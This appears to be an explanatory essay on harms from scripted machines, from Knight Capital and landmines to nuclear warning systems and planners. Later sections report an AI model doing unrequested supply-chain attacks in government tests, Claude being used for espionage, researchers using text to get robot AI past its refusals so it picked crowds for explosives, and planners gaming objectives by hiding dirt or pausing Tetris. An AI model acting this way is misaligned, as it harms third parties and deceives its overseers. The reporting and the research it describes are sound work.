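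The firm made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, roughly half of them bets that prices would fall. It eventually lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After trading started, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No program enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not show it or sound an alarm.

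The engineers then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Reverting to the previous version is a common response when a new one causes trouble, but marked orders were still arriving, and these servers now ran Power Peg too. If the orders were spread evenly, the share reaching the faulty function rose from one in eight to all of them. Knight had no procedure for automatically halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance for staff on when to disconnect it from the market.

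The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them, but the SEC's detailed order accounts for the whole sequence without any computer malfunction. Each server followed the code installed on it. The engineers lost control because they did not know which code that was and because they based their remedy on a wrong guess about the cause.

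### Following a robot that had failed

Operators at Tyler and Knight had little evidence, at the crucial moment, of what was wrong. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a Georgia Institute of Technology experiment that tested what people do when they have just seen a machine perform badly. Paul Robinette and his colleagues asked each of 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a fire alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

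The main experiment had 26 participants. Half had seen the robot take an efficient route and half a roundabout one, according to the slides in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. All 26 followed it. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests of more serious failures. Of the 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and only three left through the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World (2016). Some followed it even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

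The roundabout group had only 13 people. If only 80% of the public would follow such a robot, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in 18. The result therefore shows that most people like these volunteers would follow the robot, but not that nearly everyone would.

People might also behave differently in a real fire. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers acknowledged that the volunteers may have realised they were in no danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do. Following the robot could also have been reasonable, since a machine built for evacuations might have information that smoke had blocked the main exit. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants stopped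 trusting a robot that had made mistakes, so the time pressure or the setting probably mattered.

### Whether fluent systems attract more trust

People placed this trust in a robot that had a sign, some lights and a pair of mechanical pointers. They may trust machines that hold conversations more easily, but such machines don't have to be ones that learn. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a scripted program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room.

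A more recent study, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), looked at learned systems. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used AI assistants at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. The survey relied on people's own accounts and can't establish whether confidence caused them to check less.

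A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* the same year examined loss of practice at four Polish clinics that had introduced a machine-learning system to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the system found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop, but it is what Bainbridge's account of unused skills would predict.

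Neither study compared a learned system with an equally reliable scripted one, so they can't settle whether fluent learned systems attract more trust. There is some reason to expect that they do, because a scripted machine often stops or shows an error code when its rules don't cover a situation, while a language model usually produces another well-written answer. There are exceptions among scripted machines, such as the Therac-25, which displayed a precise and badly misleading dose.

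Over-reliance may also do more damage when the machine's work is harder to follow. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office workers who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Bainbridge advised that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a speed and by methods people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Programmers can write a scripted machine to work this way, but training doesn't guarantee that a learned system will use methods people can follow.

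### When a supervisor makes a machine safer

Human supervisors do prevent harm. Hager took the Therac-25 out of service and found what triggered a fault its manufacturer had missed. Supervisors can also respond to situations that nobody wrote a rule for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge's paper, criticises engineers for treating variation in how people work as a liability, when few of their safety measures would work without it.

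But a supervisor can stop an accident only with a warning, enough time, a working stop and knowledge of what stopping will do. If each of these is available in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all four are available in only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

of them. Such a supervisor would still prevent about two-thirds of the accidents, which is well worth having but a long way from making the machine safe. In practice the conditions are not independent, because a fast or confusing failure can remove several at once.

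A warning has to be rare enough for people to take seriously and clear enough for them to act on. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse. Knight's 97 e-mails were accurate but had no effect.

The time condition is easy to state. If people need *t*₁ seconds to notice a problem, *t*₂ to understand it and *t*₃ to act, and the machine takes *t*₄ to stop, they can prevent the harm only if

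*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ < *T*

where *T* is the time from the first sign of trouble to the injury or loss. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was suitable if operators could safely leave the process alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. With somewhat less time, well-practised responses might help. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

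A stop button must also leave the machine in a safe state. A lift can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and cutting the power to the Moscow chess robot would not necessarily have opened its gripper. Scripted machines have an advantage here, because engineers can often work out in advance what an interruption will do at each step, and operators can rehearse it. Nobody at Knight had done this before removing the new code.

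Predictable rules do little to warn operators of a failure or give them more time to respond. A machine that has run perfectly for years gives its operator little reason to watch closely, and knowing its rules doesn't slow it down. The Therac-25's software cut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. That was too short for an operator to react but long enough to harm the patient. AECL's plan for correcting the machine added a separate circuit that shut off the beam after a single high pulse, without waiting for the software or the operator.

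## Deliberate misuse and scripted machines in weapons

Nobody at the Tyler clinic or Knight Capital intended harm. A machine's reliability protects people less when someone does, because a reliable machine carries out an attacker's instructions as exactly as anyone else's. The people who control a machine may use it against others, an intruder may change its instructions, or its makers may have designed it as a weapon.

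### Owners and makers who intend the harm

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could cheat emissions tests. The software detected official tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, according to US regulators, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated that the extra pollution in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths. Because the estimate comes from an air pollution model, the individual victims cannot be identified.

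A decision by a few people affected millions of cars because every copy of the program applied it. The case also weakens a common argument for fixed rules, that a machine will behave in use as it did in the test. These cars applied the same rules everywhere, but one rule was to detect the test, so they behaved differently outside it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring them on the road.

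People can also use a machine for a purpose its makers never intended. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it by remote control towards a gunman who had killed five officers, and set off the charge. Whether or not that was justified, officers made every decision, and the robot let them act from a safe distance. Its controls could not have distinguished this use from the ones it was designed for.

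### Changing someone else's machine

A machine's action depends on its input *x*, its short-term record *s* and its rules *θ*. An intruder can replace *θ* or supply a false *x*, and the machine will compute its action as reliably as before. It can't check who wrote its rules unless a designer has given it a way to do so.

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) examined what an intruder could do to a factory robot from a major manufacturer. They started from the requirements that such a robot read its sensors accurately, carry out its control program, move precisely and avoid hurting people. They found weaknesses that let them take complete control of the robot's controlling computers remotely, and they demonstrated some of the ways an attacker could then violate those requirements. They list possible consequences that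 include injuries to workers after an attacker disables safety devices, and tiny defects in the robot's products. Such a defect in a car part could kill someone outside the factory.

The experiment covered one robot, although Quarta and colleagues argue that shared standards and designs make it representative of many others. They also surveyed 50 specialists, of whom 20 replied. More than half of the respondents did not think an attack was realistic, and 30% had robots accessible from the internet. Twenty replies are too few for reliable percentages, but a separate internet search found 28 exposed robots. Factories are also slow to install software fixes, because an update can stop production or introduce new faults.

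The same researchers noticed that manufacturers were moving safety functions from fixed wiring into software. The makers of the Therac-25 had done this, which left patients dependent on a program that contained a mistake. The risk of deliberate attack is another reason to keep some protections separate from the software, since an intruder on a network may be able to rewrite a software speed limit but cannot remove a fence.

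Attacks of this kind have damaged real plants. Quarta and colleagues mention one on a German steel mill in 2014 that left staff unable to shut down a blast furnace. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, in late 2009 or early 2010. These centrifuges often broke, but the researchers had expected fewer replacements and considered Stuxnet a possible cause. A later chapter in a volume from the Project on Nuclear Issues, a programme for nuclear policy specialists, treats Stuxnet as the established cause.

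The physical damage was limited. The attack destroyed roughly one in nine of the about 9,000 centrifuges in place at the plant, and Iran went on stockpiling enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes how an earlier version of the worm also took over the plant's monitoring system and kept the operators unaware of the attack. The attackers had deliberately removed the warning that the operators needed in order to step in.

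Both the Stuxnet worm and the controllers it attacked at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant were scripted. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, but the worm's programmers had written it to do damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. A fixed rule can therefore be highly selective when its programmers know the target in detail. Few groups could have acquired that knowledge, and most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it.

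### Robots in shops and homes

Researchers have since found ways to break into robots that almost anyone can buy. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports a detailed inspection of the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The researchers found some sophisticated protections but also critical weaknesses, and showed that an intruder could use the robot to secretly collect data or attack other systems.

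In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed that he could take full control of one version of Unitree's G1 robot from within Bluetooth range, without a password. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reported that no corrected software version had been publicly confirmed at the time. A few days later, Unitree released an update that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme also said that one compromised robot could pass the attack on to the next, though he had tried this with only two robots in one room.

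The same article describes a weakness in Shark robot vacuum cleaners that let one machine send commands to another and, on some models, access its camera. The manufacturer fixed this in July 2026 through its online service, so owners didn't have to install anything. Three Spanish researchers found more serious weaknesses in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Someone on the robot's internal network could steer it without logging in, or stop the real operator from regaining control. Spain's cybersecurity agency, which published the findings, knew of no fix.

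These were demonstrations by researchers, but in 2024 malicious intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. A vacuum cleaner is too weak to do much more, whereas the same intrusion into a robot that can lift a person would be far more dangerous.

A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference opened a database of such weaknesses in December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the database has 255 entries specifically about robots, and about half of them have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot entries could seriously affect physical safety. The database includes only weaknesses that people have looked for and reported, so it cannot show how common they are, but it suggests that robot makers fix known weaknesses less often than makers of AI software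 do.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, found very large differences in security between manufacturers. The survey highlights Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has separate cryptographic keys for each robot and verifies that nobody has altered its built-in software. It concludes that security currently depends on each maker's engineering decisions and that standards and regulation have little influence. None of these protections depends on whether the robot is scripted or learned. The G1 may use trained components to walk, but Laflamme got in through its wireless setup and a cloud service, which are ordinary software.

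### The landmine

A landmine is about the simplest machine that can kill a person without anyone giving the order at that moment. A pressure-operated mine contains no computer, but it behaves like a program with one rule. If *w* is the force on the plate and *w*₀ the force needed to set it off, then

*a* = explode if *w* ≥ *w*₀, and otherwise *a* = wait

This rule does not depend on who the person is, so a soldier, a farmer and someone clearing mines will all set off the mine if they press hard enough. Raising *w*₀ so that only vehicles set off the mine would spare people on foot, but a bus would still set it off, just as an armoured carrier would. The rule also has no end date, so it still applies after the war ends. Some mines have timers that destroy or disable them, which shortens the period of danger, but the trigger still does not distinguish between people.

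The 2026 edition of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual *Landmine Monitor* recorded 6,929 casualties in 2025, 84% of them civilians, according to Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026) reports that 1,955 people were killed, 4,930 were injured and the fate of 44 is unknown. Children made up half of the civilian casualties whose ages were recorded, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026).

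The total was about 4,700 in 2022 and has risen by almost half since then. *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (UN News, 2025) puts it at 6,279 in 2024. These totals include casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when they were used, so they overstate the harm from mines alone. The clearest figure for fixed triggers is the 1,530 casualties that Arab News reports for improvised mines, which explode when a person or vehicle presses on them or disturbs a tripwire. These mines caused more casualties than any other type of device.

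Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country, because both sides in its civil war use mines widely. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the worldwide total to new use, production and acquisition. In Syria, however, the mines followed the same rule as before, and casualties still rose by more than half to 1,602, mainly because people returned to contaminated land after the Assad government fell.

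The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left it, citing the threat from Russia, and Ukraine has announced a suspension that the treaty does not allow. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that the five withdrawals were the first since the treaty came into force in 1999. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty in the same period, and it still binds 162 countries.

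Governments that want mines value their lack of judgement. A mine works around the clock without an operator or a radio link that an enemy could jam, and it deters soldiers because they know it will detonate whoever triggers it. The Insider reported that Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against mines, doubts that they are effective in current wars and asked how they could protect a country from drones.

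A learned system could in principle be less dangerous than a mine, because a camera and a trained network might distinguish a child from a soldier, which a pressure plate cannot do. But the network might not do so reliably. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that specially prepared data can make a neural network misidentify what it is shown while reporting high confidence. Governments have discussed in Geneva how much a weapon must be able to distinguish.

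### Drones sent to a set of coordinates

A drone flown to preset coordinates also follows a fixed rule, but people choose where and roughly when it explodes. Germany used the same idea in 1944, when it began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. Each had an autopilot that kept it on course and a counter that sent it into a dive after a preset distance. The V-1s killed more than 6,000 people in Britain.

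Russia has launched tens of thousands of drones based on the Iranian Shahed-136 at Ukraine since 2022. The basic model has no camera and uses satellite signals and motion sensors to fly to coordinates entered before launch. Newer versions may carry cameras and data links, and Ukrainian officials have described one with an onboard computer for recognising targets, so a drone called a Shahed may not be scripted.

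The basic model strikes a location regardless of who is there. At 180 kilometres an hour, it needs five hours to reach a target 900 kilometres away. A building that was empty at launch may be full of people by then, and the drone receives no input that would show the difference. If jamming misleads its navigation, it still explodes, but in the wrong place. However, the people who launch it can check the target first, and its rule has no further effect once it has crashed. A landmine stays where someone placed it until a victim unknowingly sets it off, possibly decades later.

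Most of the civilians killed by such drones have not died because a machine misinterpreted its instructions. If a commander targets an apartment block, a more accurate drone is more likely to hit it. Making a scripted weapon more reliable reduces the harm from mistakes but can increase the harm from its users' decisions.

### What the rule controls

The worst outcome of a fixed rule depends much less on the rule's complexity than on what its output controls. A smoke detector and a landmine both compare a signal with a threshold, but one sounds an alarm and the other sets off an explosion that can kill someone. An extremely simple program could cause a global catastrophe if it could order the launch of nuclear missiles. Wiener already suspected in 1960 that non-learning automata were in use for "push-button war".

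| Machine | What sets it off | What it controls | When people make the last decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Pressure or a tripwire | One explosive charge | When they lay it |
| Preset drone | Reaching its coordinates | One warhead | At launch, usually hours earlier |
| Automatic nuclear warning | Sensor data resembling missiles | Screens and alarms | After the warning |
| Automatic nuclear launch | The same data, or signs that an attack has landed | Nuclear missiles | When they switch the system on |

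The two nuclear systems in the table could use the same sensors and missile-detection program, but a false alarm would frighten people in the first case and could start a war in the second.

Horowitz and colleagues report that rule-based programs have been used in nuclear operations for decades, and that early warning, command and control, and missile targeting are already partly automated in many countries. Such programs often improve reliability in predictable settings but perform poorly in new ones. Nuclear war is an extreme case of a new setting, since engineers have no record of a large nuclear attack on which to test a program meant to detect one.

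### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for attacks from the air, showed a massive Soviet missile launch because data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Duty staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected any missiles. Within about six minutes, the officers concluded that there was no attack.

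The second alarm, on 3 June 1980, came from a hardware fault rather than a test. Screens at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The staff noticed that different command posts were showing different numbers and that the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a 46-cent chip in a device that passed messages between the command posts.

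The device constantly sent messages to show that the line worked, and these normally showed 000 missiles. The faulty chip sometimes replaced a 0 with a 2. NORAD later changed the routine messages so that they contained only the line's status. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described both alarms in a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1980.

Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars could not yet have confirmed an attack or ruled one out. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had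 apparently set off the alarm.

Petrov's job was to assess the warning and pass it up the chain of command, though popular accounts sometimes say that he refused to launch Soviet missiles. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. Much of the story also depends on his own recollection, including his admission that he had not been certain.

The American officers mainly compared their screens with other sources of data, and a program could do the same. Petrov had no other source and relied on his idea of what a real attack would look like. A programmer could have written a rule to ignore attacks by fewer than, say, twenty missiles, but only if someone had anticipated the situation, and an enemy who knew the rule could have exploited it.

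Intuition can mislead people as well. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal and Cournoyer, 2022) examines past cases in which countries came close to using nuclear weapons. It describes decisions as a product of reasoning, gut feeling, biases and random variation between people, which in a crisis may combine to make escalation more likely. Three correct judgements are also weak evidence that people can be trusted to judge correctly. If officers reached the right conclusion only 37% of the time, they would still get three out of three about one time in 20. The historical record may also be biased towards correct judgements, because a serious enough mistake might have left no historians to record it.

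### Automatic warning and automatic launch

Even an imperfect human check makes a large difference. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years, at random. Over 40 years it will produce four on average. If each one leads automatically to a launch, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is

1 − e⁻⁴ ≈ 98%

If people recognise 99 of every 100 false alarms, the expected number of mistaken launches falls from 4 to 0.04, and the chance of at least one falls to about 4%. These numbers are invented, and 4% is still a terrible risk of nuclear war. The calculation also holds only if officers judge each alarm for themselves. Horowitz and colleagues warn of over-reliance on the system during a crisis, and officers who always accepted its warnings would launch on every false alarm, just as an automatic launch system would.

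The real system closest to automatic launch is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand". Most reliable information about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, and from interviews in the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009). According to them, Perimeter was meant for a situation in which an attack had killed the country's leaders:

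1. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shaking of the ground.
3. The system would check whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff.
4. If there had been explosions and the General Staff was silent, a small crew in a deep bunker would have the authority to act.
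5. The crew could launch special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the order to fire the remaining missiles.

Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, with no crew, and that the country's leaders rejected it. The version with a crew entered service in 1985. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. How it works today is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm that a crew still makes the last decision. The available evidence does not support the common description of Perimeter as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself.

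Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. Leaders who receive an uncertain warning may want to fire before enemy missiles destroy their own. If they know that retaliation will follow even if they die, they can wait to see whether the warning is real. This is a serious argument for partly automating retaliation, but it depends on the system waiting for actual explosions instead of acting on a warning. It also depends on sensors and communication checks that nobody can test under the conditions they were designed for.

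Horowitz and colleagues expect governments to accept risky automation when they fear losing their ability to strike back. They say a government might also automate its launch procedures, or threaten to, in order to frighten an opponent, or automate its nuclear forces because it fears a coup and trusts very few of its officers. None of these motives requires a system that learns. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues considered machine learning too immature for nuclear operations and thought cautious bureaucracies unlikely to adopt it early. The older rule-based technology was reliable enough that a government might be tempted to use it.

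### What help an attacker gets

A scripted machine mostly extends an ability its user already has. An army that can choose a target can strike it from farther away with a preprogrammed drone, and the people who built Stuxnet could damage centrifuges in another country because they already knew how the plant worked. A general AI model can also help people do things they did not know how to do, by explaining, planning and changing the plan when something goes wrong.

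Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack and 10 of them know how. A tool that makes each attacker ten times as destructive raises total damage tenfold but leaves the number of attackers at 10. A model that teaches another 40 people raises total damage fivefold, but the police now have 50 attackers to find. Which is worse depends on the weapon, because a few capable people with a very destructive scripted machine can be more dangerous than many newly trained people with knives.

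An expert can write a scripted attack program that people without the same skill can run, although it only works in situations the expert prepared for. In 2016, one of the creators of Mirai, a program that took over cameras and other household devices, published its code, and other people soon used it to launch their own attacks.

A scripted weapon cannot adapt to a countermeasure its programmers did not plan for, and the WannaCry worm shows how much this can matter. In May 2017, WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. Each copy began by trying to contact an unregistered web address and was programmed to stop if it received an answer. When the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, new infections stopped doing damage. The worm could not change its own code in response, so only people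 could get around the fix, by writing a new version.

AI models can take over some of the work of responding. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few points. The group succeeded in a few cases, and Claude sometimes reported finding login details that did not work. The only public account is Anthropic's own, and the attackers were evidently already skilled.

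More recently, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network before the model's release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for this attack, and its targets were outside the task, so the test measured unwanted behaviour more than help for criminals. But a model that can devise and complete such an attack unprompted could presumably do so for a user who asked, if its safeguards failed.

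Developers can train an AI model to refuse commands, a safeguard that scripted machines seldom have. A bomb-disposal robot, for example, goes wherever its operator drives it. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes experiments in which robots controlled by AI models rejected plainly malicious commands. Barez and his colleagues got past those refusals using only text, and in one trial a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places for an explosive device. To make a traditional factory robot do this, someone would have had to program the search for crowds. Barez recommends protections that do not depend on the AI model being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

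The evidence that AI models will let beginners make biological weapons is much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

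The trial is strong evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. Laboratory work takes steady hands and the ability to notice when cells look unhealthy, as well as good instructions. The trial is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. That range includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The participants also did not have the more capable models that companies released in 2026.

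## Fixed programs that search for their own plans

A machine can choose its own responses without learning. Programmers write down what the machine can do, what each action leads to and how to score the results. The program then searches for a plan by computing many possible ones and choosing the one that scores best. Its rules stay fixed, although nobody wrote down the plans it produces.

### A planner with four actions

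A simple planner needs a set of states (descriptions of the situation), a set of actions, a model that gives the state each action leads to, and an objective that scores each plan. Programmers can write all of these by hand and keep them fixed.

Imagine a cleaning robot in a room with two dirty floor tiles. It starts on the left one, and each of its actions takes a minute:

- Scrub the tile. A tile is clean after two scrubs, and scrubbing has no effect through a cloth.
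- Cover the tile with a cloth.
- Move to the other tile.
- Wait.

Each tile can be dirty, half scrubbed or clean, and either covered or uncovered. That makes six conditions per tile and, with two positions for the robot, 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 states. A ceiling camera counts the dirty tiles it can see at the end of each minute, with half-scrubbed tiles counting as dirty. The objective is to make the total over five minutes as low as possible. The program proceeds as follows:

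1. It lists every sequence of five actions. There are 4⁵ = 1,024.
2. For each sequence, it uses the model to work out the state after every minute.
3. It adds up the visible dirty tiles.
4. It carries out the sequence with the lowest total.

| Plan | Visible dirty tiles after each minute | Total | Tiles still dirty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub, scrub, move, scrub, scrub | 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 0 |
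| Cover, move, scrub, scrub, wait | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cover, move, cover, wait, wait | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

The robot covers both tiles and cleans neither. No plan has a lower total, and of these three plans, those that leave the floor dirtier score better. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in a way its author did not want. No one told the robot to hide dirt, and it learned nothing. The programmers may have included the cloth to protect the floor from paint.

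They could fix the objective by having the program record each tile where the camera has seen dirt. A recorded tile would count as dirty until the robot had scrubbed it twice, even if a cloth covered it. The three plans would then score 5, 8 and 10, so the robot would scrub both tiles.

The objective still depends on the record, which can differ from the floor's actual condition. Two scrubs with a dry brush remove a tile from the record without cleaning the tile. New dirt enters the record only if the camera sees it, so a robot that could turn the camera to the wall would get a perfect score from then on.

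Even if the robot measured dirt perfectly, its objective would leave out everything else that people care about. If it could lock the door, it could keep the floor clean by keeping everyone out. The programmers could add a penalty for locked doors, but they can write penalties only for plans they have thought of. With four actions and five steps, they could read through all 1,024 plans. With 20 actions and 20 steps, there would be about 10²⁶, too many to check. It is often safer to take away the cloth or the key than to add a penalty.

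### Wiener's bottle factory

The bottle factory in Wiener's 1960 article has the same problem. Its program is designed to maximize productivity, and unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The number of bottles a factory makes is a reasonable stand-in for its profit as long as people buy them. Suppose each bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 15, and customers buy up to 8,000 a day. If the factory makes 8,000 a day, it earns $400. If it makes 15,000, it loses $300, although its output has nearly doubled.

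A simple rule to run every machine at full speed would be enough to ruin this owner. A planner with the same objective could also find ways to raise output that the owner never considered, such as skipping maintenance or making the glass thinner, if its model included those options.

Wiener compared such machines to magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He also warned that a machine trained for war on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. That machine would learn, but the error would be in the scoring rules that people wrote for it.

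### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. The fixed-weight programs Wiener described scored each legal move and played the highest-scoring one. Deep Blue applied a far more detailed scoring formula to positions many moves ahead, and examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Its engineers and the chess masters who advised them set most of the weights by hand, with some automatic tuning based on records of games, and the program did not learn while it played.

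A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, possible sequences of three moves by each side. Deep Blue could skip many of these, but it still examined more positions in one second than a person checking one per second could examine in six years.

Deep Blue's engineers had access to every rule in the program, but they could not predict its moves. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov by playing those moves themselves, and none of them was able to beat him. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move instead. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he suspected a person had helped, which IBM denied.

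The engineers could still predict that the moves would probably be good. People who use a planner often know what result it will aim for but not how it will get there. That is convenient if the objective is what they want, but if it isn't, they may not recognize a harmful plan until the machine has carried out much of it.

### The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. Tom Murphy published the paper on 1 April in the proceedings of a humorous conference, but the program is real.

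The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, which hold facts such as the score and the player's position. Murphy recorded himself playing a game briefly, and his software looked for combinations of bytes that tended to go up as he played. It treated further increases as progress. A second program then searched for sequences of button presses that produced them. It ran the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console exactly. The emulator was a perfect model of the game, and the program could save the game, try a sequence, score the result and go back.

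Murphy's first version tried all 256 combinations of the eight buttons for each frame of video and chose the best. Mario mostly twitched on the spot, because a single frame's input rarely affects progress in the next frame. The later version kept about 40 possible futures, each lasting up to 800 frames (about 13 seconds), and used them to choose the button presses for the next ten frames.

This version discovered tricks that Murphy had not programmed. *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, counts any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. The program used this mistake to make Mario bounce off an enemy above him and reach a platform.

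The program played Tetris very badly. Placing a piece earns a few points at once, which probably counted as progress, so the program stacked pieces quickly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

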